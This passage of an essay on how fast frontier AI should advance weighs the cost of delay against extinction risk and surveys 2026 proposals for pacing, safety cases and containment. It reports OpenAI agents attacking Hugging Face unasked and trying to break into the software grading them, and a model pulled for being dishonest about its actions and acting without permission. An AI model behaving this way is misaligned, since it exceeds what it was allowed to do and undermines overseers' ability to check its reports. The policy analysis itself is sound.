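| Yes | Yes | A new layout for a website | Trust in the source, if somebody watches the results |
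| Yes | No | A new timetable for a whole railway, starting on one day | An outcome check in simulation, and a tested way to go back |
| No | Yes | A new drug, or the fusion reactor | Outcome checks that start small, and enough understanding to know what might appear late or only at full scale |
| No | No | Releasing a gene drive, or training the first superhuman AI system | Human understanding of the effects, as well as every other available check |

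A machine-checked certificate can replace the other grounds in any row, but only for requirements that people can state exactly. A certificate may be enough for a theorem, because mathematicians can withdraw the theorem if they find that they misread its statement. For a gene drive, a certificate could cover the genetic sequence but not the effects on birds that eat the mosquitoes.

If people can't get the understanding required in the last row, they should refuse the plan or change it. For example, biologists could ask for a gene drive that dies out after a few generations. The company with the new AI training method could keep its system off the internet and pause periodically for review.

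OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an arrangement like this with three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in sealed environments, then employees use it, and then the public does, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI can't yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour, so it depends more on containment. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI accepts that these precautions slow its releases.

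Stages protect people only if the first stage is safe. During a test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the software grading them. The harm therefore began at the stage that was supposed to be safe.

### What a month of delay costs

The same quantities appear in the public argument over how fast AI should advance. Some people put most weight on *c*, the loss from delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

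About 5 million people die in the world each month. If better AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to 600,000 more deaths. But there are about 8 billion people alive, so the delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 13,000. Even if AI could prevent every death, a reduction of more than about 1 in 130 would be enough.

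Delay would probably also do less harm than it seems. Even with stronger AI, new drugs would need years of trials, and people could keep using the AI systems they have while they waited. Geoffrey Irving told Reed that if all training of new models stopped, the existing ones would still bring a long period of economic growth, because businesses have barely learned to use them. He accepts that stronger models would do more, but he would rather have the time.

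So counting lives gives advocates of speed only a weak argument against anyone who takes extinction seriously. Their better argument is that delay may not reduce the danger, either because people wouldn't use the time well or because less careful developers would go ahead.

Amodei has changed his mind about whether people would use the time well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the rule, *d* was close to zero. He now thinks current models offer almost endless insight, and that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spend it on alignment.

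That depends on lessons from today's models carrying over to superhuman ones, which Irving doubts. He still wants to slow down now, partly because extra time would let companies use safer training methods that are two to ten times slower. Carlsmith worries that a lasting global pause would be very hard to achieve, which is one reason he wants AI systems to do alignment research in whatever shorter period people can get.

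The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants to stop frontier AI development altogether. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where slowing to 50 isn't enough. The comparison holds if nobody can see the danger coming. Amodei's case for slowing down instead of stopping works only if people get some warning and act on it.

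### The 2026 dispute over pace

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, they included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, which don't exist yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause. The tools they wanted would give either of the two laboratories a way to make sure that everyone else waited too.

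Amodei went further in September. He worried about how much AI was speeding up its own development and about the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators without waiting for other companies.

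Two days later, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). But his government had already slowed particular models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of a model. Trump was refusing a general slowdown, the kind that would address a race.

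On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". A colleague other than the author writes a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If nobody responds to an urgent alarm in time, training stops automatically.

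Requiring a case before a run *continues* is sensible because it divides one large decision into stages and lets reviewers use what the model has done so far. But the reviewers still work for a company that loses money when they say no. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

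OpenAI did cancel a release around then, that of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, so the decision delayed it by less than two months. Tests could detect this flaw, but a hidden one would probably take longer to find.

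### What followed

The companies have slowed some of their training but have kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Zvi's *AI #195* lists new models from OpenAI and Google in the same period. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

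In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced longer delays on 30 November and asked for a law. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work during that time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

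Fourteen days is very little time to understand a new model, given that specialists needed longer to review one 199-page proof. Häggström supposes that once AI systems are building their successors, six more generations might separate today's models from dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Six waits of that length would total 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of his "extra year or two". The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep working with their older models during each wait.

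A company's lead over its competitors limits how long it can wait without an agreement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay therefore uses up a large part of one company's lead. If American companies waited together, they might get 6 to 12 months, but waiting two years would require either Chinese cooperation or a larger lead. Amodei wants to pursue both, through talks with China and export controls on chips. Zvi thinks the American lead is already larger than Amodei estimates, which would mean that waiting uses up a smaller share of it.

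Any agreement also depends on companies being able to check on each other. Zvi reports that outside evaluators haven't received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. Amodei's proposed law would let the authorities block training as well as releases, which would at least penalise a company that went ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would hold this power, and that the rules would protect companies rich enough to comply.

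A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved, and would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Limiting the gap between AI systems and people would also limit how hard the systems' plans are to check, so this proposal is the closest any of the companies has come to tying the speed of AI to human understanding.

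The gap is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, alongside other tests. Companies could easily compare perplexity scores, but the scores don't show whether a person can follow a model's plans. A company could also use reinforcement learning to make a model a much better planner without changing its perplexity.

Anthropic says it will delay its next model again if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January. *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may give Amodei's proposed law a better chance than it had under Trump's allies.
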